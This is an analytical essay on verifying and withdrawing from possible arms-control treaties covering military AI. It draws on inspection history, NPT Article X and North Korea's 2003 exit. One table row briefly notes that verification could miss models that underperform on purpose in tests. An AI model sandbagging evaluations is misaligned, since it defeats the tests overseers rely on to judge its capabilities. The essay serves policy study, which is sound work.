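American officials misread such a refusal before they invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and it had good reason to fear them. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so an inspector who learned enough to clear Iraq of suspicion would also have learned how to get past his security. American officials couldn't rely on their own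 intelligence either, because Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991.

The evidence about Saddam's motives is strong, since it includes captured recordings of his meetings. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam while it demanded inspections, and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

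Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". But a factory that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections for any deal on land or air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had dwindled, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had already used them to check limits on German forces, though Germany had lost a war and was in no position to object.

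Cold War negotiators mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. A ban on nuclear tests faced a similar problem. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, the American and Soviet positions in early 1963 differed only on how many inspections to allow each year. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

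Intermediate-range missiles were harder to verify than missiles in silos because their launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might have learned about its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. American officials devised a narrower scheme for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which would give inspectors access to one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the chance of detection good enough.

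The trade-off has mattered in these three settings, whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The INF case does not fit the theory neatly, because Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections largely after deciding that the army was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Other leaders might have considered the same inspections an intolerable risk, so the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it and how much they want an agreement.

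### Telling military technology from civilian

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, nevertheless find that technology itself explains a good deal. Almost all technology is dual-use, with both military and civilian applications, so they rate weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

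A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish requires closer inspection. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because inspectors examining one weapon will see technology that many others rely on. Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 technologies on distinguishability and integration, and count 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
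|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements mostly relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. States reached almost no agreements. |

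Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Its one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Space technology moved into this group in the 1970s, as satellites became more versatile and armies and businesses came to depend on them. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would expose too much about its other space systems.

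Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the dead zone as well. Any difference between a military AI system and a civilian one is likely to lie in the code, so an inspector would need access to the system's inner workings. But armies and companies will probably use similar code for many other purposes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) reports that firms already object that publishing one system's code may expose weaknesses in others. It adds that governments sometimes deliberately maintain ambiguity about AI to delay commitments and keep their options open.

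The forecast for AI is extrapolated by analogy from technologies such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe excluded from their data any technology that only improves other weapons, which is what AI usually does. They had a good reason, since states have had little incentive to limit such technologies and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

The uses of AI that a treaty would limit differ in how easily inspectors could tell them from permitted uses and in how widely the same technology is used for other purposes. An autonomous drone is close to the worst case, because the same aircraft can fly with or without software that selects targets, and drones have many other military and civilian uses. Software in a nuclear command system has a much narrower purpose, but states would still keep inspectors out to protect secrets. A large data centre is easy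 to recognise, but nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a chatbot or a targeting system.

The two studies share an author but disagree about SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe say that American analysts became better at identifying Soviet missiles mainly because the missiles had changed, not because satellites had improved. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. If this is right, states can sometimes make a weapon easier to verify by building and deploying it differently. They could, for instance, confine autonomous weapons to a few distinctive models at declared bases, though this would not help detect software hidden in an ordinary drone.

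### What inspectors could check

Several research groups have recently worked out how states could check compliance with limits on AI, and most start with computing hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, points out that the most advanced AI needs this hardware and that large-scale development is detectable. The computing power used to train such systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also prefer to track hardware, because data and algorithms are harder to control.

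| What to check | Proposed method | Readiness in 2025–26 | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Satellite images, power and customs data, site visits, chips that report their location | Outside monitoring and visits are possible now; location reporting needs more work | The size and location of a state's computing capacity | Hidden chips, and what the known ones are doing |
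| Large training runs | A cap on total computation, monitors attached to chips, a jointly verified data centre | Not verifiable now, but probably within five years of serious effort | Commercial secrets, and military work on the same machines | Small projects and more efficient training methods |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A register of models, digital fingerprints, certified evaluations | Mostly proposals | A model's abilities and weaknesses | Secret copies, and models that underperform on purpose in tests |
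| Deployed weapons | Examination of the device and its code | Very limited now, and still limited after five years of effort | Sensors, tactics and vulnerabilities | Software installed after the inspectors leave |
| The presence of a human decision | Records of approvals, observed exercises, notices to legislatures | No established method | Targeting procedures and how fast they work | Whether the person had time to think |

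A state can begin checking chips without its rival's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, which include monitoring heat signatures and electricity use, checking customs records and large financial transactions, and rewarding whistleblowers. Such evidence can reveal that a rival has built a large data centre, but states need more access to locate individual chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare on-site counts by inspectors, which could start immediately, with chips that can prove their location remotely.

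Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. The coalition would enforce the cap by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. Harack and colleagues think such a rule is unverifiable today but could become verifiable with about five years of serious effort. Their scheme would attach special-purpose monitoring hardware to chips in data centres. States would also create a data centre that all sides had verified, where they could analyse sensitive information without exposing it.

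This resembles the sensor at the missile factory, which gave inspectors the information they needed and little else. Harack and colleagues also test their proposals against deliberately unfavourable assumptions, supposing that developers can spread training across many small data centres at little cost and that better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips. That makes their conclusion more credible, but the equipment still has to work against a government determined to defeat it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including features built into chips, monitors attached to them and measures involving personnel. They warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies.

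Even excellent monitoring equipment might not make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state can also use monitoring information for other purposes, so a technology that improves monitoring may make the other side more reluctant to accept it. This problem would be especially serious in data centres if intelligence agencies ran their own work there alongside commercial projects.

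A trained model is a file that its owner can copy. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how states could certify the results of a model's safety tests, and Harack and colleagues discuss registering models and identifying them by a digital fingerprint. These methods could show that a particular model meets agreed standards, but they could not show that a state has no other models, which is much harder to prove.

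All these methods suit the largest AI projects better than individual weapons. A drone that recognises vehicles might need only a small model, which a state could train well below any cap. Harack and colleagues rate verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of effort, because detailed checks would be technically difficult and politically unwelcome.

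Such weapons can also behave differently after an inspection. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that modern AI systems may respond differently to new inputs and that their behaviour can drift after deployment. An army can also install different software. A certificate that a drone needs human approval to fire would be accurate on the day of the inspection but become less reliable over time.

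Human judgement is even harder to check. An army could record every approval, but the records would be its own, and an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour would leave the same kind of entries as one who examines each target. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify their legislatures about certain offensive uses of autonomous systems. To protect secrets, governments would disclose only that an internal review had taken place and what it concluded about proportionality. The paper concedes that a government could avoid the duty to notify by never making the finding that triggers it. Foreign inspectors would presumably get even less information than the legislature.

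Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit technology, because others can often see the effects of an action. They acknowledge that nobody can respond until the damage is done. The damage may also not show whether anyone broke the rule. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes the American missile that destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. Journalists who investigated concluded that the likely cause was a targeting failure, not a malfunction. Outsiders could see the strike, but they would need American records to know how carefully a person had reviewed the target.

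Rules about behaviour are most useful when the forbidden act itself is visible. For example, states could check a ban on flying armed drones within an agreed distance of a border without knowing who or what was controlling them. Such a ban would reduce the risk of accidental clashes, but it wouldn't stop either side from building more capable drones.

### Whether AI changes too fast for treaties

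Verification systems take years to design, and critics doubt that they can keep up with AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* similarly argues that weapons already in service, such as uncrewed aircraft and boats, have outpaced rules written for simpler, non-adaptive systems. Perry World House replies that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, whatever the laboratories do.

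Coe and Vaynman's model helps to assess this reply. For verification, the important speed is how quickly a cheating state could acquire a usable forbidden weapon, which is roughly what λ measures. With the earlier numbers, where one failed attempt in five is detected, the deal needs a surplus of only about 0.8 if the chance of success in each period is 0.05, 1.8 if it is 0.1, and 3.0 if it is 0.2. Treaties are therefore easier when armies acquire weapons slowly, as they were when battleships took years to build.

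But militaries are slowest to absorb AI the first time. An army needs years to buy drones, connect them to a network and train people to use them. Once it has done so, it may be able to install a better AI model as a software update. Breakout, a quick move from a permitted capability to a forbidden one, could be as simple as removing human approval from a targeting system. In this respect military AI looks more like the commercial aircraft of the 1930s than like a battleship. Diplomats gave up trying to limit those aircraft because states could convert them to military use so quickly. So although Perry World House's argument is a good answer to the claim that any treaty would be obsolete by the time it took effect, it does little to address the fear of sudden cheating.

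Slow absorption can also make cheating more rewarding. OpenAI illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to buy twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. In the scenario, before the last submarine first deploys, sensing technology will be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's planned life. Turning a laboratory result into a network of sensors in the ocean would take much more work. But if a rival built such a network, a navy that needs decades to replace its submarines couldn't respond quickly. In the model, this would increase G, the gain from successful cheating, even if λ stayed low.

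Vaynman and Volpe cite research showing that states can benefit from cooperation even under uncertainty if they write flexible provisions into an agreement. A cap on computation, for instance, could fall automatically as algorithms improved. Getting states to negotiate in time may be harder.

*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised 2026) explains why limits on weapons tend to arrive late. The first state to develop a technology keeps it secret so that rivals can't copy it. Rivals keep their own work secret too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it can't win. Canfil supports this with a formal model, two case studies (weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and data on agreements since 1850. He finds that limits on future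 weapons appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their lead will be short.

Commercial AI doesn't fit Canfil's theory very well, because companies release many of their models and governments can test a rival's products. A leader in AI therefore has better warning of a rival's progress than leaders in the theory usually do. But a government doesn't get that warning about the software inside another country's weapons or command systems, and may not learn how advanced it is until a war begins.

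## What withdrawal clauses permit and why states insist on them

A government that might not discover a rival's progress until a war has begun will want to be free to leave any treaty that limits its own weapons. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal, but the terms vary widely. Where a treaty sets no terms for withdrawal, the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply.

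### The Vienna Convention's default rules

Under the Convention, a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent (FCDO, 1980). If the treaty doesn't provide for ending or leaving it, a state has no right to leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

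The drafters of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties could not agree on which treaties imply a right to leave. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes a 1963 proposal by the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock to list the kinds of treaty that states could leave, such as trade agreements and alliances, and the kinds that would continue indefinitely, such as disarmament treaties. The final text contains no such lists. A military AI treaty without a withdrawal clause would probably be permanent, but a government that wanted to leave could argue that it had the right to, since some scholars regard withdrawal as an inherent right of states.

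A state may also respond to a material breach by another party. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty without legal grounds or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The injured state may end or suspend a two-party treaty, but a treaty with more parties can be ended only if all the parties other than the violator agree. A state acting alone can suspend the treaty towards the violator if the breach specially affects it. It can stop complying towards everyone if the breach is serious enough that it "radically changes the position of every party". Arms treaties are obvious candidates for this last rule, because a state that gives up a weapon relies on all its rivals doing the same.

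The rule on changed circumstances is much narrower. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change that its own violation caused. Rapid progress in AI would be a weak ground for withdrawal, because everyone who might negotiate a treaty now expects it.

A state that relies on either ground must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement, and if they don't reach one within a year, any of them can begin conciliation through the UN. A state alleging a breach would also need evidence. With a withdrawal clause, a state can leave without meeting these requirements.

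### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

A state that withdraws from a treaty may field the same weapon as one that cheats, but the legal consequences differ. As Helfer explains in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), a state that withdraws properly has done nothing unlawful. It doesn't have to defend its conduct after leaving before the treaty's tribunal or submit to penalties the treaty authorises. The remaining parties can deny it the benefits of membership and pressure it in other ways, but they can't treat its departure as a breach.

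A state that withdraws from a treaty must keep complying until its notice expires, and it remains responsible for any breach it committed before then. It also keeps its duties under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. A government that left a ban on autonomous weapons would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Helfer gives two reasons why a government that could cheat in secret might still leave a treaty openly. First, a public threat to leave gives it leverage. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. Second, open withdrawal may do less damage to a state's reputation than cheating, because the state has at least followed the rules, though Helfer adds that abandoning a broad set of commitments can do more harm than breaking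 one of them. The argument about reputation is weaker for military AI, because a secret violation doesn't damage a state's reputation until somebody discovers it, and with software that could take years.

### Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT is the best-known withdrawal clause in arms control, and lawyers have argued about much of its wording. It recognises each party's right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". According to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), the Soviet Union thought a detailed clause unnecessary because states could always leave, and worried that listing conditions might seem to deny this. The United States insisted on a clause, saying the Senate would require one. The text satisfied both by affirming the right before attaching conditions to it.

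A party may leave "if it decides" that the conditions exist, so the departing state is the first, and perhaps the only, judge of whether they do. The American lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, thought that such clauses leave every question about the events "exclusively to the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party".

To withdraw, a party must decide that there have been "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", a phrase that comes from the 1963 test-ban treaty. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, recall that the British and Americans first proposed a list of specific grounds, including a violation by another party and a dangerous test by a state outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, didn't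 want China to think the wording referred to it, so the negotiators settled on something vaguer.

During the NPT talks, American officials said that violations by other members would be grounds for withdrawal, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned wars and the end of NATO. Egypt argued that withdrawal should depend on actual violations, or on one state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Nigeria wanted to add "important international developments" to the permitted grounds. Neither preference got into the text, which is one reason lawyers can still disagree about its meaning.

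These events must already "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the departing state. Brazil proposed also covering circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" those interests, but the proposal found little support. If negotiators copied Article X into a treaty on military AI, a government that left because it expected a rival to make a breakthrough would have a weaker legal case than one that left in response to a weapon already in service.

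A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must state the events that led it to withdraw. The test-ban clause, reproduced in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, required only three months' notice to the other parties. Brazil objected that the Council would include states outside the NPT, which should have no say in decisions about it. Romania wanted to drop the statement of reasons. The superpowers kept both additions, and Bunn and Timerbaev believe they did so to let others judge the reasons and to let the Council deal with a withdrawal that threatened peace.

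Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council can review a withdrawal but cannot veto it. The Council's power to respond comes from the UN Charter, so it could act against a threat to peace even if the withdrawal were lawful. But a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it. That makes the requirement to notify the Council nearly useless against the United States, China or Russia, whose restraint would matter most in a treaty on military AI.

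### Whether a state must leave in good faith

If the departing state decides whether its own reasons are sufficient, Article X might seem to permit withdrawal for any reason. The United States took roughly that position in 2005, when it told a conference of NPT members that they had a "sovereign right" to leave the treaty. Joyner (2012), considering whether Iran could withdraw, also counts the NPT among treaties whose text lets a party end its obligations unilaterally.

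Other lawyers think the right has limits. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* cites Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but held that its decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith". Otherwise, he reasoned, the clause would defeat the basic principle that states must keep their treaties. The treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, whom Nielsen and Simpson quote, makes the narrower point that a state required to describe the extraordinary events must have some grounds for its decision. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) likewise argues that Article X is not unconditional. Bunn and Timerbaev apply this standard to North Korea and consider its stated reasons for withdrawing inadequate.

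The two positions are closer than they look, because a state can have the right to make a decision and still abuse that right, for instance by inventing a threat. The duty of good faith probably rules out inventing a threat, but it would be much harder to invoke against a government that exaggerates a real one. The text supports this middle view, because a duty to state reasons would serve little purpose if any reason, or none, were enough.

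In practice, good faith would restrain withdrawal from a military AI treaty less than withdrawal from the NPT. Other governments can investigate a nuclear test or an undeclared reactor. But a state could justify leaving an AI treaty by citing secret intelligence about a rival's targeting software, and the other members could neither confirm nor disprove the claim. Most would probably then decide how to treat the departing state on political grounds.

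### Notice, reasons and war in four other treaties

Other weapons treaties have different withdrawal terms. The table draws on the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, and on the landmine convention as reproduced by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. The clause on chemical weapons comes from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The text of New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, comes from "The World and Japan" Database (2010).

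| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives notice | Reasons required | Bar on leaving during armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | One year | The UN Secretary-General, who informs the other parties | None | Yes, until the conflict or occupation ends and the state has finished releasing or resettling the people whom the law of war protects |
| Landmine convention | Six months | All parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | A full explanation | Yes, until the conflict ends |
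| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | All parties, the treaty's Executive Council, its depositary and the Security Council | A statement of the extraordinary events | No |
| New START | Three months | The other party | A statement of the extraordinary events | No |

The bar on leaving during a war appears in the two treaties closest to humanitarian law, which protects people in wartime and would do little good if armies could discard it once fighting began. New START was meant to keep a balance between two rivals, and each wanted to be able to react quickly if the other upset it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a weapon for largely humanitarian reasons but has the short notice and supreme interests clause of a strategic treaty, so a treaty's subject doesn't dictate its exit terms.

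Article 9 of the CCW governs withdrawal from any annexed protocol, so it would apply if states added one on autonomous weapons. A state could leave the protocol and remain in the CCW, but leaving the CCW would take it out of every protocol. Either way, it would have to give a year's notice but no reason. Negotiators who preferred a separate treaty would have to write their own withdrawal clause.

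The bar applies if the state is at war on the day its year of notice expires. A government planning an attack could therefore give notice more than a year ahead and be free of the protocol before it attacked. The state it attacked would not be at a legal disadvantage. Under Article 7, members remain bound among themselves but owe nothing under the protocol to an enemy outside it, unless that enemy accepts and applies the rules. An amended version of the CCW's first article, which UNHCR reproduces, extends the Convention to civil wars. A state that has accepted the amendment would also have to stay in the protocol if it was fighting rebels when its notice expired.

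These terms are demanding, but the CCW applies only to armed conflict and occupation. Unless a protocol added duties for peacetime, it would restrict how armies use autonomous weapons without stopping them from building any. Each protocol is also optional, so a state can belong to the CCW without accepting one on autonomous weapons.

### Why governments want a way out

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiating a treaty don't know how circumstances will change or whether their partners will behave, and a clause gives them an easy way out if the treaty turns out badly. Other things being equal, more states should ratify a treaty with such a clause, and they may accept deeper or broader duties. A state whose circumstances change can also leave openly, when it might otherwise have stayed and cheated.

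The same clause weakens the treaty once it is in force. A member may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that would rather cooperate have less reason to invest in complying if their partners might soon leave. Under a treaty on military AI, every army might keep forbidden software tested and ready in case another member leaves. Helfer concludes that negotiators must find terms strict enough to discourage opportunists but loose enough for states to sign.

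The NPT's history fits this argument. West Germany and Italy worried that NATO might dissolve, wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force, and resisted a permanent promise to forgo nuclear weapons while others kept theirs. The superpowers wanted a treaty of indefinite duration, but West Germany was one of the states it most needed to cover. To bring in West Germany and Italy, the superpowers accepted a withdrawal clause, a review conference and an initial term of 25 years. Because they made these concessions together, nobody can say how much the withdrawal clause contributed by itself.

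The claim that exit clauses produce deeper commitments is plausible but less well supported. Helfer supports it mainly by reasoning, and historians can't examine the treaties that states would have written without such clauses.

In Helfer's account, a ban on leaving also discourages states from joining if they aren't serious about complying. That would help a small group of countries that wanted to set an example, but it would be a serious drawback in a treaty meant to restrain the leading military powers, since the reluctant states are the ones whose weapons cause the most concern.

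Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist whose work Helfer summarises, treats withdrawal clauses as one of several ways to make an agreement flexible. In a random sample of 142 agreements, she and a co-author found that 60 per cent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. This counts against the idea that states insist on an exit when their security is at stake. However, most of the sampled agreements had only two parties, and a state may not need an exit from an agreement that will soon expire. In another of Koremenos's samples, of 146 treaties, two-thirds had a fixed duration.

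A fixed term lets states try an arrangement, see how it works and bargain again. International coffee agreements lasted five to seven years, and their members expected to renegotiate them. Koremenos studied the NPT as another example. Its members met in 1995, at the end of its initial 25-year term, and extended it indefinitely, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

A fixed term is attractive for military AI because governments don't yet know how well verification will work or which of them will be ahead in ten years. A five-year treaty would commit them to less than a permanent one. But a state that wants to leave a fixed-term treaty can wait for it to expire, without having to identify any extraordinary events or answer to anyone for leaving. New START lasted ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and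 the Russian Federation*, the extension ran to 5 February 2026.

### How much warning a notice period gives

A notice period gives the other members time to respond. They can bargain with the departing state, which may take back its notice at any time before it takes effect, as North Korea did in 1993. They can also prepare for the weapon that state may build.

Suppose a state announces its withdrawal, complies until the notice period ends, and only then begins work on the weapon. If the notice period is N and the work takes time B, the other parties will face the weapon N + B after the announcement.

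A non-nuclear member of the NPT that already has enough material for a bomb must give three months' notice, or about 90 days, before it withdraws. If it then needs 60 days to build the device, the other members have 150 days' warning. Under a CCW protocol requiring human approval before drones fire, a state would have to give a year's notice. If its engineers could then remove the approval step in three days, the other parties would have 368 days' warning, more than twice as long, although the forbidden step takes a twentieth of the time.

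| | Bomb from ready material | Drone software without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period (N) | 90 days | 365 days |
| Work needed (B, assumed) | 60 days | 3 days |
| Warning if the work starts after notice expires (N + B) | 150 days | 368 days |
| Warning if the state does the work secretly before notice expires (N) | 90 days | 365 days |
| Warning if the state ignores the notice period and others detect the work after 20 days | 40 days | None |

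Secret preparation removes B from the calculation. The nuclear state could assemble its bomb before the notice expires and reveal it on the ninety-first day, but it would have to violate the NPT while inspectors still had the right to visit. If the protocol restricted only the use of such weapons, the army might be able to write and test its new software without violating anything, then load it on the day the withdrawal took effect.

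A state that ignores the notice period also removes N from the calculation. The other states then have only the part of B that remains when they discover the work. If they discover it after 20 days, they have 40 days left for the bomb project, but the drone software has already been in service for 17 days. Extending the notice period from one year to five would make no difference in either case.

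The CCW's long notice period would therefore protect other members only from a government that chose to wait. A government that could secretly finish the work in three days would have little reason to wait, unless it cared about its legal reputation or feared a leak. It might even give notice as a distraction, so that its rivals planned for a danger a year away.

How much warning rivals need also varies. If they fly similar drones, they could remove their own approval step within days of discovering the cheating, so the cheat's advantage would be brief. But they could respond this quickly only if they had kept the software ready, which would leave every member able to abandon the limit within days. Rivals that needed new air defences would want years of warning.

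Negotiators might gain more by lengthening B than by lengthening N. For example, they could require drones to carry a physical component that prevents firing without an operator's signal. An army would then have to modify its aircraft one by one, which would take longer than a software update and involve more people who might talk. The rule would still work only if inspectors could check the component.

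### Whether removing the clause would help

A treaty with no withdrawal clause would be legally harder to leave, but past cases suggest that determined governments leave anyway. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, and Indonesia later left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. But when North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights treaty in 1997, UN officials said it could not, and the country later submitted an overdue report under that treaty.

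Helfer points out that the states which left these organisations came back within a few years and agreed to describe their departure as a temporary absence. The lack of a withdrawal clause may have helped, because it gave everyone a legal reason to act as if membership had never ended. But a country can resume its seat at the World Health Organization fairly easily, whereas one that had built autonomous weapons during its absence from an arms treaty would have to give them up to return.

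Removing the withdrawal clause would also change which states sign. The United States insisted on one in the test-ban treaty and the NPT partly to satisfy its Senate, and West Germany and Italy wanted one for their own reasons. China, Russia and the United States would probably be at least as cautious about AI, which changes faster and whose military value is harder to predict. If they stayed out, the treaty would permanently bind countries that had little part in the race.

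A member that felt trapped could also break the treaty. Leaving it no other way out has some advantages, because its rivals could then suspend their own obligations and sanctions would have a firmer legal basis. This might deter a country that depends on foreign trade or protection. But a great power would have less to fear from sanctions and more reason to cheat in secret, so its rivals could lose both the announcement and the months of continued inspection that a lawful exit would have given them. Because violations are so hard to detect in military AI, that loss outweighs the advantages.

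A treaty on military AI would probably do better with a withdrawal clause than without one, if the clause required long notice, a statement of reasons and inspections until withdrawal took effect. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, took a similar view of the NPT. Ford reports that he thought it impossible to deny members the right to leave, but believed other states could still discourage them from using it.

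## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: who left, who threatened to and who stayed

Members of the NPT have had the right to leave since it took effect in 1970, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Iran has threatened to leave several times, but by early December 2026 it had not given formal notice, despite renewed UN sanctions and two wars with Israel and the United States.

Only one state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. That record is weaker evidence that treaties hold than it seems, because several of the states that most wanted nuclear weapons either never joined or broke the treaty without leaving it.

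### North Korea's notices of 1993 and 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. Foreign Policy In Focus recounts that by then it was already suspected of extracting enough plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor for one or two weapons. The IAEA authorised a special inspection of undeclared sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, it cited both a military exercise that it considered threatening and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors.

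The Security Council had three months to respond. Most of its members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, China objected, so the resolution only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, which it refused to do. The Acronym Institute thinks China wanted to push the United States into negotiating. The United States did negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and help in obtaining two power reactors.

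The arrangement collapsed late in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because the rest of the notice period had run in 1993. It also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003). It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, less than four years later.

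The withdrawal clause probably did little to help North Korea get the bomb. If the suspicions about Yongbyon were right, North Korea extracted its first plutonium while still a member, and it expelled the inspectors before announcing its withdrawal. Its public notice of withdrawal in 1993 even led to a freeze that lasted about eight years. Defenders of the treaty have more trouble explaining what followed the second notice, because other governments had almost four years' warning of the nuclear test and did not prevent it.

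### Whether North Korea has legally left

North Korea says it ceased to be a member on 11 January 2003. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the announcement as ending a ten-year "moratorium" on the 1993 withdrawal, but Article X doesn't mention pausing a notice. If North Korea took its notice back in 1993, as Bunn and Timerbaev put it, a new three-month notice period had to start in January 2003, and it ended on 10 April. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003) used that date. When the three months ran out, VOA reported, the Japanese government still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

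Opinio Juris' *Did North Korea's Nuclear Test Violate International Law?* (2006) quotes the American lawyer Frederic Kirgis's answer to Japan's argument. In his view, the three months' notice in Article X is a promise rather than a condition of leaving, so a state that gives too little notice breaks the treaty but still leaves it.

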